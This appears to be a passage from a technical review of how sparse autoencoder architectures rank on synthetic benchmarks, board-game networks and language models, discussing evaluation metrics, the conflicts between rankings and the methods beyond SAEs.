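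If the SAEs were wider, perhaps with one latent per feature as in the other toy model, the task was different from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. If the average is taken over the latents, the conflict is harder to explain, because dropping the one-to-one rule can only raise such an average. BatchTopK should then have scored at least as well as before, but it scored less than half as well.

Training is another plausible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK SAEs, and especially Matryoshka SAEs, had many latents that almost never activated at an L0 of 15. They take this as a sign that training gets stuck in poor solutions. To reduce the problem for Matryoshka SAEs, they added a loss term that trains the inactive latents of each nested dictionary separately. This improved the Matryoshka scores, most of all at low L0. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for the artificial data.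 Without these changes, both architectures might have done much worse.

The reconstruction scores also suggest a training problem. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK explains 0.098 less variance than TopK, but on language models SAEBench found BatchTopK slightly better at preserving the model's predictions. Neither paper tests whether training causes this conflict, so it remains unexplained. A direct test would add TopK to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, with 4,096 latents, the same training data and GT-MCC as the score.

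Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's lead as an artifact of their simplified toy model. They point out that on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts score close to fully trained ones, and that the same is true of the other architectures. This is weak evidence about TopK, because their controls show that these tests often fail to distinguish learned features from random ones. TopK also leads on SynthSAEBench, which includes correlations and hierarchies among features, and this suggests that its lead doesn't depend on features being independent. But TopK has no similar lead on language models, where SAEBench places it in the middle group.

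They also argue that a more realistic toy model could only be harder, because three of the four architectures fail even on independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest otherwise. The same three architectures recover features much better on SynthSAEBench, which is more realistic in its hierarchies and correlations but also less crowded.

### Networks trained on board games

The chess and Othello networks that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues studied fall between toy models and language models, because the networks are real but the experimenters know the exact state of the board. The chess network was trained on transcripts of 16 million human games and the Othello network on transcripts of 20 million random games. Neither was given the board state, but the chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from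 both networks' activations.

The team explained in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* that researchers were otherwise mostly judging SAEs by looking at inputs that activated some of the latents and giving a gut reaction. Their alternative was two scores. Coverage takes each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the latent that classifies it best, and averages the F1 scores:

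$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t; g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties, and latent $i$ counts as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value. The other score, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. On another 1,000 games, it predicts a property is present whenever any latent precise for that property is active, and computes the F1 of the predicted board.

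An SAE that splits concepts can do well on reconstruction but badly on coverage. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and four latents each detect a different 250 of them and no other positions. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Together they detect all 1,000 positions, with an F1 of 1. Such splitting may be why the best chess SAEs scored much lower on coverage (0.48) than on reconstruction (0.85).

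The study compared ReLU and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. ReLU SAEs with p-annealing (P-anneal) did about as well as Gated SAEs and better than ordinary ReLU SAEs, both on the board scores and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. On language models, ordinary ReLU SAEs also did worse than the other two methods on the labeled tests, which don't separate Gated from P-anneal. But SAEBench found that Gated preserves the model's predictions better than P-anneal, so ranking by reconstruction on language models would place Gated above P-anneal, even though their board scores were similar.

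The chess and Othello results can't settle the conflict over TopK and Matryoshka because the study included neither. Its control for surface cues, which ignores pieces on their starting squares, would be worth copying in one that includes both. Without this control, a comparison of architectures could partly measure how well each one stores facts that are the same at the start of every game.

### The rankings side by side

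The table combines these results with SAEBench's ranking. "High", "middle" and "low" are relative to the other architectures in the same column, and a dash means the study didn't include that architecture.

| Architecture | SynthSAEBench, original results | SynthSAEBench, L0 of 100, results with TopK | Independent features, unequal frequencies | Board games | Language models, labeled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
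| Matryoshka | High | 0.375 | 7–9% | – | High, mainly at an L0 of 40–200 |
| BatchTopK | Middle | 0.489 | 7–9% | – | Middle |
| JumpReLU | Middle | 0.499 | 7–9% | – | Middle |
| TopK | – | 0.825 | 43% | – | Middle |
| Gated | – | – | – | High | Middle |
| P-anneal | – | – | – | High | Middle |
| ReLU | Low | – | – | Low | Low on most tests |
| Matching Pursuit | Low | – | – | – | Low on probing and absorption |

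ReLU's place in the first column comes from a variant of SynthSAEBench with deeper trees. ReLU did poorly on every score in that variant, and the overall pattern was otherwise the same.

Five architectures appear in both the first and last columns. In both columns, Matryoshka is first, and ReLU and Matching Pursuit take the last two places. If the two orders were unrelated, this would happen one time in 30. That calculation overstates the evidence for agreement, because the last column combines separate experiments and several tests. But chance is probably not the best alternative explanation for the agreement.

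### Whether the agreement reflects a shared assumption

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark's results transfer to language models, because the benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in those models. These include Matryoshka's lead, Matching Pursuit's poor probing results and the near tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. But they knew about these patterns when they published the generator, and they included hierarchies because earlier work had found that SAEs struggle with them. Reproducing the patterns is therefore weaker evidence for transfer than predicting new ones would be.

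Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep general concepts separate from the narrower ones below them, and two thirds of SynthSAEBench's features belong to trees of general and narrow concepts. The first three sizes of the Matryoshka SAEs' nested dictionaries (128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents) match those of the trees' levels (128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features). The features at the tops of the trees are also the most common, so the smallest dictionary has exactly one latent for each of them. Nobody knows which dictionary sizes would fit a language model.

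Matryoshka's lead doesn't depend entirely on this match, since it also outperformed the other methods when each parent had two children instead of four and the trees had more levels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the overlap between features, the correlations between trees, how often features occur and how much their strengths vary. None of these experiments removes the trees, which would be the most direct test of whether Matryoshka's lead depends on them. Matryoshka does badly in Korznikov and colleagues' toy model, which has no trees, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU also do badly there, so the result doesn't show that the lack of hierarchy caused Matryoshka's poor performance.

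Matching Pursuit was also designed to handle hierarchies, but it does poorly on both SynthSAEBench and Gemma-2-2B. So an architecture doesn't score well on the benchmark just because it was designed for hierarchies.

A shared assumption is a problem only if it is wrong, and language clearly contains hierarchies. SAEs on language models do absorb general concepts into narrower ones, as the generator's designers expected. Nobody knows what share of a model's features belongs to such hierarchies. If it is much smaller than two thirds, SynthSAEBench exaggerates Matryoshka's advantage.

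Matryoshka's advantage in language models also depends on hierarchy. Part of its lead came from SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using. It still leads on RAVEL and absorption in SAEBench, but both involve hierarchy. Absorption is the fault that Matryoshka is meant to prevent, and RAVEL's city attributes include country and continent, where the country determines the continent. In Vafaii and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka had no reliable lead over BatchTopK on the more varied tasks of sae-probes, or on RAVEL at an L0 above 400. The toy-model and language-model results therefore agree that nested dictionaries help an SAE keep general concepts separate from specific ones, but not that they improve its overall quality.

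The order also depends partly on settings that researchers can't check against a real model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of features vary much more, ReLU SAEs had the best GT-MCC of the five architectures, and they don't know why. If feature strengths in language models vary that much, the ranking by GT-MCC at the standard setting would be misleading.

The encoder correction in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* suggests that small improvements may transfer less well from toy models to language models than differences between architectures do. A researcher could reasonably use planted features to reject a design that fails badly or to find out why it fails. Choosing between two good designs, or tuning one, still requires tests on a language model.

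### Methods other than sparse autoencoders

All these rankings compare SAEs that reconstruct activations. Shi and colleagues describe two other families of methods, which decompose a network's computation. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input, using a few active latents. Parameter decomposition splits the network's trained weights into components.

None of the studies compared here scores either kind of method both on planted features and on labeled concepts in a language model. SynthSAEBench would need major changes to test these methods on planted features, because it generates activations directly and so has no layer for a transcoder to approximate and no trained weights to split. A suitable toy model would need planted computations, such as a known rule that turns "Tokyo" into "Japan", as well as planted features.

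Board games are a more practical starting point because the network and its weights are real. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from UCLA, trained JumpReLU transcoders and JumpReLU SAEs on a network that plays Othello on a six-by-six board. Replacing parts of the network with either kind barely affected its ability to choose legal moves. To score a latent, the thesis fits a decision tree that predicts when the latent is active from yes-or-no properties of the game, and computes the tree's F1. This reverses the direction of coverage, which uses latents to predict properties. A latent that stands for a combination of properties can score well, but the average could be high even if many properties have no latent. Comparing transcoders with SAEs would therefore require both scores and the same control for surface cues.
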